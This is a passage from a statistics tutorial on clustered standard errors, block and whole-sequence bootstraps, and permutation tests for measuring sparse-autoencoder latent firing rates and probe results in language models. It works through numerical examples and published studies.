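In the example, the unweighted mean of the per-sequence rates is 1.9%, with a standard error (their standard deviation divided by √k) of 1.1 percentage points. The choice between the two averages should depend on the question, not on which has the smaller standard error. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, average a model's uncertainty over generated text and find that weighting tokens equally suits structured tasks such as mathematics and coding, while weighting outputs equally suits story writing.

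### Page views grouped by user

Companies that test changes to a website have the same problem as token researchers. They assign users at random to the old or the new version, but many of their measurements concern page views, such as the share of views that lead to a click. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe how Microsoft handles this. They divide total clicks and total views by the number of users, which turns the click rate into a ratio of two averages over independent users. The delta method then approximates the ratio by a straight line near its expected value. In the notation used here, the variance is

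Var(p̂) ≈ (s_x² − 2p̂s_xm + p̂²s_m²)/(k × m̄²)

where s_x² and s_m² are the variances of the counts and the lengths, s_xm is their covariance, and m̄ is the mean length. The expression in the first bracket is the variance of xᵢ − p̂mᵢ, so this is the clustered formula in another form. For the five sequences it is 102.5 − 119 + 50 = 33.5, which again gives a standard error of 0.65 points.

It is easy to forget the covariance and measure each count from the average count of 8, instead of from the count expected for a sequence of that length. The standard error then comes out at 1.13 points, and sequence 5 looks extreme because it has 24 firings, although it is just a long sequence that fires at close to the average rate.

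Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on 1,000 simulated datasets with about 1,000 users each. Some users had about 2 page views and others about 30, and heavy users clicked more often. The pooled click rate varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.00895. The delta method estimated this as 0.00908 on average, while the naive formula gave 0.00522, 42% too small.

Deng and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimated a click rate of 0.547 when the true pooled rate was 0.667. They explain that the model gives all users equal weight. Equal weighting is only part of the explanation, because it would give an average a little under 0.5 in their simulation. A mixed model gives larger clusters more weight, but less than in proportion to their size, so its estimate of the overall mean lies between the equally weighted and pooled averages. For a latent whose firing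 rate depends on conversation length, the model's intercept would be neither the per-token rate nor the rate in a typical conversation.

### The whole-sequence bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates the act of collecting a new sample by drawing from the existing one.

1. Draw k sequences at random from the k in the sample, with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recompute the statistic from every token in the drawn sequences, counting a sequence twice if it was drawn twice.
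3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Resampling individual tokens rather than whole sequences would break them up and reproduce the Bernoulli standard error. If the sequences vary in length, the resamples will vary in total length, which is correct because new samples would also vary in length.

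For a simple firing rate, the bootstrap and the formula agree closely when there are many sequences. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The AUC of a probe, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive token higher than a random negative one, is a complicated estimator. Each token is compared with many others, including some from other sequences, so the AUC doesn't split neatly into one residual per sequence. With the bootstrap, the researcher only has to recompute the AUC on each resampled set of sequences.

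Researchers can also resample whole sequences to measure how stable a ranking is. If a study lists the ten latents that fire most often, they can rank all the latents in every resample and report how often each of the ten stays on the list. These percentages are not probabilities that a latent truly belongs in the top ten, and they can mislead when several latents fire at almost the same rate.

The bootstrap also works for medians and other percentiles, though Deng and colleagues offer a faster method. To find an interval for the 95th percentile of page-loading times, they score each page view 1 if it falls at or below the sample's 95th percentile and 0 otherwise. They calculate the clustered standard error of that proportion and convert the resulting range of percentages back into loading times. The same steps would work for a latent's activations. In simulations with 100 users, the faster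 method's intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time for normal data and 92.0% for data with a long upper tail, compared with 90.4% and 85.5% for the bootstrap. With 1,000 users, both methods' intervals contained the true value between 94% and 95.5% of the time.

When researchers compare latents or models, they should use the same resampled sequences for all of them. Suppose a second latent fires 1, 10, 2, 4 and 13 times in the five sequences, for a rate of 1.5% with a standard error of 0.45 points. Both latents fire unusually often in sequence 2, so a resample that omits it would lower both rates but change their difference much less. Resampling separately for each latent would lose this correlation. By the formula, the standard error of the half-point difference is 0.79 points if we treat the two rates as independent, but only 0.41 if we replace each xᵢ with the difference between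 the two counts. To preserve the correlation in a bootstrap, the researcher can draw one list of sequences per resample and apply it to a table with a column of counts for each latent.

### Comparing autoencoders with document-level errors

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, apply both methods to a statistic much more complicated than a firing rate: the difference between two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds. Each latent receives a weight proportional to its mean squared activation, and each autoencoder's weights sum to one. The dissimilarity between two latents is 0 if their activations are always proportional and reaches its maximum of 2 if they never fire together. An algorithm moves the weight from one autoencoder's latents to the other's, keeping the total of weight moved times dissimilarity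 as small as it can, subject to a penalty that spreads the weight out. This total measures how different the autoencoders are.

The inputs to this calculation are all averages of squared activations or of products of activations. Suvorikova and colleagues compute these averages within each document, then average over documents, which they assume are independent. They call the results document moments. To get a standard error, they approximate to first order how far each document shifts the final cost, then measure how much the shifts vary. For a firing rate, each document's shift would be its residual total divided by the mean document length.

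The main experiment used five autoencoders with 64 latents each, trained on a tiny language model that writes children's stories. The test data were the first 128 tokens of each of 768 stories about animals and 768 about family. Treating each token as an observation would have given 98,304 observations per topic. Averaged over the ten pairs of autoencoders, the cost was 1.0278 for animals and 1.0542 for family, a difference of 0.0264 (95% interval 0.0228 to 0.0300).

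The ten pairs share documents and autoencoders, so they are not independent comparisons. To account for the shared documents, Suvorikova and colleagues calculated the covariance between pairs, and in the bootstrap they used the same resampled documents for every pair. In a repeat run of the experiment, the interval was 0.0229 to 0.0291 from 100 bootstrap resamples and 0.0227 to 0.0300 from the formula. Each end of the bootstrap interval depends on only two or three of the 100 values, so small differences are expected.

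These intervals describe the five autoencoders already trained and don't account for how the result would change with new seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues left out one seed at a time and estimated a standard error of 0.0038 from the choice of seeds, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents. The interval based on seeds ran from 0.0159 to 0.0369, nearly three times as wide as the one based on documents. Documents contribute less than a fifth of the combined variance, so doubling their number would reduce the combined standard error by only about 5%. Increasing the number of seeds to 20 helped much more, giving an interval of 0.0217 to 0.0305 that allows for both sources.

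Even that interval applies to one small model. With ten seeds each, the intervals for three larger models all included zero. A clustered standard error accounts only for the sampling of sequences, so generalising to other autoencoders requires training several.

### Coverage and rare documents

Suvorikova and colleagues also checked how often their intervals contained the true value by drawing 200 samples at each of three sizes from an artificial population of documents. Bootstrap bands meant to cover four quantities at once 95% of the time did so in 94.5% to 95.5% of samples.

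In another test, they treated the 768 real stories on each topic as the whole population and drew samples of 192 to 768 stories from them. Coverage ranged from 91.5% to 97.0% across nine combinations of quantity and sample size. With 200 samples per combination, chance would produce most of that spread. But this test can't detect problems caused by kinds of story missing from the pool.

That problem was serious in a third test, where one document in 200 belonged to a rare type with a large effect on the results.

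| Documents in sample | Chance of missing the rare type | Coverage of 95% bands |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73% | 27.5% |
| 256 | 28% | 72.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 92.5% |
| 4,096 | under 0.1% | 93.5% |

The middle column follows from the one-in-200 frequency and explains nearly all of the failures in small samples. At 64 documents, 145 of the 200 samples contained no rare document, and the bands failed in all 145. Resampling can't help, because it only reuses documents already in the sample. Coverage of the complete transport plan, which lists how much weight moves between every pair of latents, was still only 85.0% at 1,024 documents, when a typical sample contains about five rare ones.

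Many latents resemble this third test. If a latent fires in one conversation in 200, a researcher needs about 600 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at all. If it never fires in the sample, the clustered formula and the bootstrap both give a standard error of zero, so it is better to report an upper bound. With k independent sequences and no firings, we can be 95% confident that the latent fires in no more than about 3/k of sequences. This bound does not limit how many times the latent fires within a sequence.

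### When there are few sequences

With few sequences, the interval should use a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution, as in Anglin's simulation. For the five sequences, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78 and widens the 95% interval from 0.7–3.3% to 0.2–3.8%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because using k − 1 degrees of freedom assumes sequences of similar size, and sequence 5 supplies half of the tokens.

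Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap when they have few clusters, following Cameron, Gelbach and Douglas Miller (2008). It keeps every sequence and randomly flips the sign of each sequence's residual total. To test whether the true rate could be 1%, we calculate the residuals around 1% instead of 2%, which gives totals of −1, 10, −2, −1 and 14. We then divide their sum by its clustered standard error, and repeat this for all 32 combinations of signs. Sixteen of them give a result at least as far from zero as the real one, so p = 0.5. These are the combinations in which sequences 2 and 5, which have the largest residuals, get the same sign. The t test gives p = 0.20 for the same data, while a test that treats tokens as independent gives p = 0.000007.

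With five sequences, the smallest p-value this sign-flipping test can produce is 2/32, or 0.0625, so it can't reach significance at the 5% level. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method also fails, even in large samples, if the clusters' residual totals have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. Firing counts in prompts of fixed length are bounded, so their variance is finite, but a corpus in which a few enormous documents hold most of the tokens may cause similar problems.

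Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using clustered standard errors or the bootstrap for small language-model benchmarks. They simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions, grouped into tasks of varying difficulty. On the smaller benchmarks, normal intervals with a clustered standard error contained the true accuracy too rarely. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. This method draws many pairs of values from a prior distribution, one for the overall accuracy and one for the variation between tasks, and weights each pair by how well it explains the observed counts. The ends of the interval are percentiles of the weighted accuracy values.

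The comparison favours the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. They also tested populations that did not match the prior and report that the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal intervals.

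For latents, however, their default prior would be a poor choice. It treats every overall rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while many latents fire on fewer than one token in a thousand. It also assumes very strong clustering. Under the beta-binomial model, the prior probability that ρ is 0.05 or lower is less than one in a hundred million. A researcher with a few dozen prompts could still use the model, but with a prior that allows low rates and weak correlation.

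Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no sample size above which normal intervals become safe. For a latent, the number of sequences in which it fires is a better guide than k.

### The case against automatic clustering

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017; final version 2023) argue that the decision to cluster should depend on the study's design. Clustering is appropriate if the researchers sampled clusters first and there are others they did not see, or if they assigned treatments to whole clusters. Otherwise the adjustment can make standard errors much too large. Abadie and colleagues reject economists' usual justification, that outcomes in the same cluster are correlated, because it would also require clustering the results of experiments that randomise individuals.

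For example, suppose a company wants the firing rate in a fixed archive of 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, and to save money it reads the latent at only 50 random positions in each conversation. With a rate of 2% and ρ = 0.05, the clustered standard error is 0.12 percentage points. But the sample includes every conversation in the archive, so differences between conversations add no uncertainty. The true standard error is about 0.06 points, close to what the Bernoulli formula gives.

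A similar argument applies to an experiment that randomises tokens. A researcher might alter the activations at a random half of the positions in each sequence, then compare a latent's firing rate at altered and unaltered positions. Differences between sequences then largely cancel. The researcher does not need to cluster standard errors to estimate the effect in these particular sequences, but does need to if the effect varies between texts and the claim is about new texts. Altering one token can also change the model's activations at later tokens, including unaltered ones, and no standard error can correct for this.

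Most claims about latents, however, concern text outside the sample. Miller's framework makes this explicit by treating benchmark questions as draws from an unseen, infinite population. If a researcher draws 1,000 conversations to learn about a chatbot's conversations in general, nearly all of the population is missing from the sample. Abadie and colleagues recommend clustering for this design.

Clustering by sequence also does little harm when tokens are uncorrelated and clustering is unnecessary. The formula then gives roughly the Bernoulli standard error with some added noise, which is about 2% of the standard error for a common latent and 1,000 sequences.

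The design also determines how to calculate the residuals. In a study with fixed numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the researcher should measure each prompt's residual from its own group's rate, for the same reason as when estimating ρ. Suvorikova and colleagues did the equivalent with their two topics by calculating a variance for each topic and adding the two to get the variance of the difference.

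## Block bootstrap for long sequences

A researcher who has only one sequence can't usefully resample whole sequences. If a latent fires on 2% of the tokens in an AI agent's 100,000-token transcript, every resample would be that same transcript, so the bootstrap standard error would be zero. The clustered formula also fails because it divides by k − 1, which is zero here. A block bootstrap instead resamples runs of adjacent tokens. This assumes that distant stretches of the transcript are nearly independent samples of the same process.

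The resulting error bar applies only to that process, for example to how often the latent would fire if the agent carried on in the same way. One transcript contains no information about how much firing rates differ between transcripts.

### Moving blocks and blocks of random length

Künsch (1989) described the moving-block bootstrap in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*. For a transcript of n tokens, it works as follows.

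1. Choose a block length L. The transcript contains n − L + 1 overlapping blocks: tokens 1 to L, tokens 2 to L + 1, and so on.
2. Draw blocks at random with replacement and join them until they contain n tokens, cutting the last one short if necessary.
3. Recompute the firing rate from the joined blocks, then repeat and calculate the standard error as in the whole-sequence bootstrap.

Each block preserves the dependence between its own tokens, while the joins between blocks break it.

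Politis and Romano (1994), in *The Stationary Bootstrap*, let the block length vary at random.

1. Start at a random token.
2. With probability 1 − 1/L, take the next token in the transcript. Otherwise, jump to a new random token. The first token follows the last, as if the transcript were a loop.
3. Continue until there are n tokens, then recompute the rate and repeat as before.

The stationary bootstrap uses random block lengths with an average of L, so the joins can fall anywhere and the resampled series is itself stationary. A moving-block resample is not stationary because its joins always fall at multiples of L.

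Both methods assume that the original series is also stationary, meaning that the latent's firing rate and the correlation between its activations at each distance do not change systematically along the transcript. A transcript in which an agent reads code for 50,000 tokens and then writes a report may violate this assumption, and Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between activations change with position even in ordinary text. *Convolved subsampling estimation with applications to block bootstrap* (2017) justifies the block bootstrap for means under much weaker conditions than earlier proofs required, and extends a related resampling method to some non-stationary series. But if the firing rate keeps rising, resampling the transcript cannot predict the rate beyond the transcript's end.

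One partial solution is to resample only within shorter stretches. In *Markov reads Puškin, again*, Sabatini (2026) treated the verse novel *Evgenij Onegin* as a sequence of vowels and consonants, divided it into stretches of 10,000 letters, and drew 250-letter blocks from within each stretch. The strength of the dependence changed over the course of the Russian original, and this trend disappeared when Sabatini shuffled blocks across the whole text. A researcher could use the same shuffling test to look for drift in a latent.

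The poem is also a real example of dependence that makes the naive error bar too wide. Vowels and consonants tend to alternate, so vowels are spread more evenly than they would be by chance. In 1913, Andrej Markov calculated from the first 20,000 letters that the variance of the vowel rate was 0.195 times its value for independent letters, and Sabatini obtained 0.199. Those 20,000 letters therefore give an estimate of the vowel rate about as precise as 100,000 independent letters would.

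### How long the blocks should be

Suppose the latent's correlation ρ_h at a distance of h tokens is 0.9^h. A latent that fires on 2% of tokens could have this correlation if its runs average about 10 tokens and the gaps between them average 500. The true design effect in a long transcript is then (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19, which raises the standard error from 0.044 to 0.19 percentage points.

When a transcript is much longer than the block length L, the moving-block bootstrap captures roughly the design effect of a sequence only L tokens long. It omits all correlation between tokens L or more positions apart and underweights correlation at slightly shorter distances.

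| Block length in tokens | Design effect captured, out of 19 | Error in standard error | Expected coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −77% | 35% |
| 10 | 7.3 | −38% | 77% |
| 50 | 15.4 | −10% | 92% |
| 100 | 17.2 | −5% | 94% |

Blocks of ten tokens capture less than half of the variance, even though the latent's runs average about ten tokens. Blocks of 19 tokens, equal in length to the design effect, would still capture only 10.8 of that 19. The stationary bootstrap does slightly better at the same average length because some of its blocks are much longer than average. It captures design effects of 9.5, 15.9 and 17.3 with average block lengths of 10, 50 and 100 tokens, but its variance estimates are noisier.

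Very long blocks make the variance estimate imprecise because there are too few separate blocks to measure how much blocks vary. A transcript of 100,000 tokens contains a thousand separate blocks of 100 tokens but only ten of 10,000. With blocks of L tokens in a series of n, the moving-block estimate of the variance has a relative standard error of roughly √(4L/3n), which for this transcript is about 4% with blocks of 100 tokens and 37% with blocks of 10,000. Künsch therefore requires L to grow with n, but more slowly, so that L/n approaches zero.

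Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, choose the length that balances these two errors. Write D for the design effect and G for 2Σhρ_h, which gives more weight to correlation at longer distances. Blocks of length L miss about G/L of the design effect. Adding the square of this error to the variance of the estimate, and minimising the total, gives

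L = [1.5 × (G/D)² × n]^(1/3)

In the example, G is 180 and D is 19, so the best block length is about 110 tokens for a transcript of 10,000 tokens and 240 for one of 100,000. For the stationary bootstrap, the 1.5 becomes 1, according to a 2009 correction by Patton, Politis and White.

D and G are unknown, so the method estimates them from the data. It finds the distance beyond which several successive correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. Correlations up to that distance get full weight, and the weights then fall to zero at twice that distance. The method puts the resulting estimates into the formula.

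The method's weak point is its cutoff, because small correlations can have a large effect if they persist over many tokens. For 100,000 tokens, the usual threshold is about 0.014. Suppose the latent also has a slow component whose correlation starts at 0.01 and falls steadily to zero over 4,000 tokens. The method could easily miss this component, which would add about 40 to the design effect, twice as much as the local part.

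Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi (2026), in *Does Anchor Selection Matter in 4D Gaussian Streaming?*, used a simpler rule to set the block length for image-quality scores on consecutive frames of reconstructed video. They estimated the integrated autocorrelation time, normally defined as the design effect of a long series, and chose a block longer than that. The estimate was about 6 frames for one scene and 47 for another, and they used blocks of 15 and 50 frames.

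The second choice was probably too short. If the correlation falls exponentially, blocks of 50 frames capture less than 60% of a design effect of 47. The scene had only 299 frames, so much longer blocks were not practical. The error may be smaller than this calculation suggests, because Dahal and colleagues resampled differences between two methods on the same frames, and those differences could be less correlated than the scores. For the first scene, they also checked that the interval's width barely changed between blocks of 10 and 50 frames. This check is useful but can't detect dependence that lasts much longer than the longest block tried.

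### Short blocks from many conversations

The block bootstrap can go badly wrong when a researcher applies it to many separate conversations. Take the earlier example of 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens, in which any two tokens from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 25.95. If the researcher cuts each conversation into ten blocks of 50 tokens and resamples all 10,000 blocks independently, the bootstrap captures only

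1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

The bootstrap treats two blocks from one conversation as independent, although their tokens are as strongly correlated as neighbouring tokens. Blocks of 250 tokens would therefore capture a design effect of only 13.45. The standard error would be 64% too small, and a 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 53% of the time.

Whole conversations are the correct blocks here. Resampling them captures the full design effect of 25.95 and requires no choice of block length. Moving blocks of 500 tokens, drawn from the conversations joined end to end, would capture a design effect of only 17.6, because nearly all of them would contain parts of two conversations.

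Automatic block-length selection won't necessarily prevent the mistake. If it uses correlations measured around each conversation's own firing rate, short blocks will look sufficient.

Comparing the rates of a few very long transcripts with their block-bootstrap standard errors can test whether the transcripts share one underlying rate. Suppose there are five transcripts of 100,000 tokens, and each transcript's rate has a block-bootstrap standard error of 0.19 percentage points. Rates of 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2% would be consistent with a single process, but rates of 0.5%, 1.0%, 2.0%, 2.5% and 4.0% would not, because their standard deviation is 1.4 points, about seven times the block-bootstrap standard error. In that case, the interval for transcripts in general should be a t interval computed from the five rates, even though it will be very wide.

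### Tests on series with short and long memory

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, tested block methods on a proportion that behaves much like a firing rate. They used one stretch of a time series to set a cutoff that should contain 90% of values, then measured the proportion it contained in the next stretch. They scored each value 1 if it fell within the cutoff and 0 if it didn't, and neighbouring scores were correlated. They asked whether a proportion such as 85% was evidence of a real fault or just chance.

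Block methods worked well when dependence was short-lived. Zhai and colleagues simulated two models in which large values come in bursts, using sequences of 524,288 observations. A test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. With the formula for independent observations, it did so 16% of the time for one model and 32% for the other. With a standard error calculated from the variation between blocks, the rates were 5.5% and 5.6%.

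Stretches of 512 observations contained only eight blocks, and the block-based tests rejected 10.5% and 12.9% of the time. Using a t distribution, with a small further adjustment, reduced these rates to 4.8% and 6.2%. The number of blocks therefore matters for these tests just as the number of sequences matters for a clustered standard error.

The results were very different for series with long memory, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum never converges. Zhai and colleagues compared the moving-block bootstrap with two other methods on simulated series with different rates of decay. The first, an autocorrelation-robust standard error, adds up the estimated correlations directly and gives less weight to those at longer distances. The bootstrap implicitly uses almost the same weights, so these two methods should give similar results. The second, block sampling, estimates how slowly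 the dependence fades and uses that to scale up the variation seen in blocks.

| Correlation between scores falls in proportion to | Moving-block, 4,096 observations | Moving-block, 1,048,576 observations | Autocorrelation-robust, 1,048,576 observations | Block sampling, 1,048,576 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/h^1.6 (short memory) | 11.0% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| 1/h (borderline) | 17.1% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 4.3% |
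| 1/h^0.4 (long memory) | 32.1% | 44.4% | 43.8% | 5.7% |

The percentages are rejection rates for tests at the 5% level. In the last row, the moving-block bootstrap got worse with more data. Its typical 95% interval was 47% of the correct width with 4,096 observations and 30% with a million.

This happens because the blocks grew more slowly than the series. Zhai and colleagues set the block length L to n^(2/3), where n is the series length, or about 10,300 for the longest series. When correlation at lag h falls as 1/h^0.4, the design effect grows roughly as the 0.6th power of the length, so a block captures about (L/n)^0.6 of the full design effect. That share shrinks as the series gets longer. The predicted ratios of interval width are 44% and 25%, close to the simulated ones.

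The third method is based on *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2013), which notes that Künsch's proof covers only weakly dependent series. With long memory, the error in a mean may shrink more slowly than 1/√n and may not be normally distributed. Block sampling allows for both, but it still rejected 13.9% of the time for the long-memory series with 4,096 observations. The theory behind this version also assumes a Gaussian linear process, and a latent's activations clearly aren't one, since most of them are exactly zero.

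Zhai and colleagues also analysed forecasts of hourly electricity demand in New England. Over a year, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 91.2%. If hours were independent, the range expected by chance would be 89.1% to 90.9%, so the excess looked significant. Block sampling gave a range about five times as wide, from 84.4% to 93.5%, which includes the observed 91.2%.

For a long transcript, plotting the captured design effect against block length helps check whether the blocks are long enough. In the example where correlation at lag h is 0.9^h, the design effect levels off near 19. If correlation instead fell as 1/h^0.4, each doubling of the block length would eventually raise the design effect by about half. If the design effect is still rising at the longest usable block length, the block standard error is probably too small.

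### Blocks of batches

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found that resampling in blocks made almost no difference to the width of their bootstrap intervals. They studied language models that pass each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and compared ways of choosing the experts. For each pair of models, they calculated the difference in average prediction error on each of 50 batches of text. The batches came in order from Wikipedia articles, so adjacent ones might have been correlated. Resampling blocks of five or ten batches gave intervals at most 1.09 times as wide as resampling batches individually.

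Zhai and colleagues resampled single observations from a time series, so their blocks had to account for all of the dependence. The most important difference is that Ternovtsii and Bilak resampled averages over the tokens in each batch. If tokens within a batch are correlated, these averages vary more, and even the ordinary bootstrap includes that variation. The factor of 1.09 therefore measures only the extra effect of correlation between batches. Treating tokens as the observations could have made the intervals much too narrow.

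Pairing also removed some dependence, as it did in Żatuchin's comparison of models, whereas the time-series study had no pairs to subtract. There was no sign of the slow, persistent dependence that made the moving-block bootstrap fail in the simulations.

However, 50 batches are only a weak test for such dependence. They contain five separate blocks of ten, and the variation between those blocks is measured around their own average. This would make the block intervals about 10% narrower than the ordinary ones even if the batches were independent. For the pair of models that differed most, the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.013 to 0.012 with blocks of five and 0.011 with blocks of ten. A ratio close to one is therefore compatible with moderate correlation between batches.

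## False positives when latents and probes are tested on tokens

A standard error that is too small makes chance differences look significant. These false positives add up when researchers test every latent in an autoencoder to find those that fire more often in, say, deceptive conversations than in honest ones.

### The error rate of a naive 5% test

Suppose a latent has the same true firing rate in both groups. The usual test divides the observed difference by its standard error and calls the result significant if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If tokens were independent, this would happen in 5% of samples. But if each conversation belongs to one group and both groups have a design effect of D, the cutoff is only 1.96/√D true standard errors, as in the earlier calculation of coverage. For a standard normal variable Z,

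false-positive rate = P(|Z| > 1.96/√D)

With the earlier design effect of 25.95, a test that treats tokens as independent has a cutoff of only 1.96/5.09, or 0.385, true standard errors. When the groups don't differ, it still finds a significant difference about 70% of the time. With 500 conversations of 500 tokens in each group and a rate of 2%, any difference above 0.08 percentage points counts as significant, although the true standard error is 0.20 points.

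The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, each difference must reach 4.67 naive standard errors to pass. That is only 0.92 true standard errors, and a difference at least that large arises by chance 36% of the time. The table shows how many latents would pass if none differed between the groups.

| Design effect | False-positive rate at 5% | Latents passing without correction | Latents passing after Bonferroni |
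|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 819 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 17% | 2,700 | 16 |
| 10 | 54% | 8,800 | 2,300 |
| 25.95 | 70% | 11,500 | 5,900 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does even worse. It aims to limit the share of false discoveries among the latents that pass, but its cutoff loosens as small p-values become more common, so at a design effect of 25.95 it would pass about 68% of the latents. Both corrections account for the number of tests but require each p-value to be valid on its own.

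These figures assume that every latent has the same design effect. If half had a design effect of 2 and half 49.9, 0.1% of the first half and 51% of the second would pass the Bonferroni threshold. Ranking latents by naive significance therefore favours those whose firings cluster most strongly, which are likely to include the topical and persona-like latents that researchers hope to find.

The calculation also assumes that the differences are approximately normal. That is doubtful for a latent that fires in only a few conversations, especially at a cutoff as extreme as 4.67 standard errors.

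### Separate groups and paired measurements

*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* uses the term *Design A* for experiments in which all observations from a cluster share one condition. Its example compares normal mice with mice lacking a gene, using several measurements from each neuron. All measurements from one neuron come from the same genotype, just as all tokens in a deceptive conversation have the same label.

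A permutation test for this design shuffles the labels across whole conversations, keeps the group sizes fixed and recomputes the difference in firing rates. If b of B shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose a latent fires 12, 7, 6 and 3 times in four deceptive conversations and 5, 2, 1 and 0 times in four honest ones, each 100 tokens long. A test on tokens gives p = 0.0006. But there are only 70 ways to divide the eight conversations into two groups of four, and four of them give a difference at least this large, so the exact p-value is 0.057.

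With 16,384 latents, a permutation p-value can't pass a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level with fewer than 327,679 shuffles. A thousand are usually enough if the researcher applies each shuffle to all latents at once and records the largest test statistic among them. A latent is then significant if its real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of those maxima. This method also accounts for correlation between latents. The statistic should be the difference divided by its clustered standard error, because with raw differences the most variable latents would largely determine the cutoff.

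Shuffling assumes that the groups are alike in every relevant respect when the null hypothesis is true. If deceptive conversations are much longer than honest ones, the test can reject the null hypothesis because of length alone. The clustered statistic also reduces this problem.

The calculation changes when the measurements are paired. Suppose a researcher runs the same eight conversations with and without an extra instruction at the start, and counts a latent's firings on the same 100 tokens each time.

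| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| With the instruction | 23 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 88 |

The appropriate permutation test randomly swaps the two counts within each conversation. Only two of the 256 combinations of swaps give a total difference as large as 16, so p = 0.008. A test that treats tokens as independent gives p = 0.18. A t test that uses one rate per conversation but ignores the pairing gives p = 0.55, because it counts the large differences between conversations as noise.

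If a conversation's two rates have equal variances and a correlation of c, the design effect of their difference is D(1 − c). With D = 25.95 and c = 0.9, the design effect is 2.6, and the naive test still has a false-positive rate of 22%. For the same D, the naive error bar is too wide when c exceeds about 0.96.

### Reasoning latents and lexical cues

A study that counts each text, rather than each token, as one observation can still misidentify what a latent responds to. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that seem to track reasoning. Each comparison used 1,000 texts containing written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, each cut to at most 64 tokens. They recorded a latent's highest activation in each text, which gave 2,000 observations rather than up to 128,000 token-level ones.

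They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within groups, and kept the top 100. Candidates needed a d of at least 0.3 and had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected rank test. With 1,000 texts per group, the standard error of d is about 0.045, and the largest of 16,384 values produced by chance would typically be about 0.18. In the main experiments, the average d of the selected latents was between 0.68 and 1.04, so sampling error can't explain the differences.

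But words such as "wait" and "therefore" are also more common in reasoning text, and a latent that detects one of these words could separate the two groups. To check, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of doing this and classified each latent by its largest effect. In the main experiments, activation rose by a d of at least 0.2 for 45% to 90% of the candidate latents, and by at least 0.8 for 23% to 66%.

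Choosing the best of eight attempts makes a chance result only slightly more likely. With 500 texts per condition, a d of 0.2 is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so fewer than one latent in 100 should reach it by chance in any of the eight attempts.

Ma and colleagues compared the original and injected texts with a t test for independent groups, even though the injected texts were the original texts with tokens added. A paired test would have been more precise, but it wouldn't have changed the classifications, because any d of 0.2 or more was already significant at this sample size and the categories otherwise depended on d alone.

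Scoring each text by its highest activation is a more important limitation, because one inserted token can raise the whole text's score even if the latent fires much more widely in real reasoning. In one configuration, inserting tokens raised the average score from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may respond to both a verbal cue and an aspect of reasoning.

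They then had a language model write counterexamples for 248 latents that had responded little to injected tokens. These included ordinary text that activated the latent and paraphrased reasoning that did not. The model classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. This is evidence against treating any of them as a pure detector of reasoning, but it doesn't show how often they would be wrong on typical text, because the counterexamples are not a random sample.

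Clustering can't fix a lexical confound. If a latent for "wait" fires in 60% of reasoning texts and 5% of ordinary ones, that difference is real. It should reappear in new samples, and more texts would only make it more significant. Testing whether the latent responds to reasoning requires a different comparison, such as with ordinary texts that contain "wait" as often as the reasoning texts do.

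### Random networks as controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because they tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Several measures of the random network's activations correlated at p < 0.05 with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Each observation was an average over a sentence, so these false positives came from multiple testing, and a Bonferroni correction should remove them. As the calculation above shows, false positives caused by treating tokens as independent can remain after this correction.

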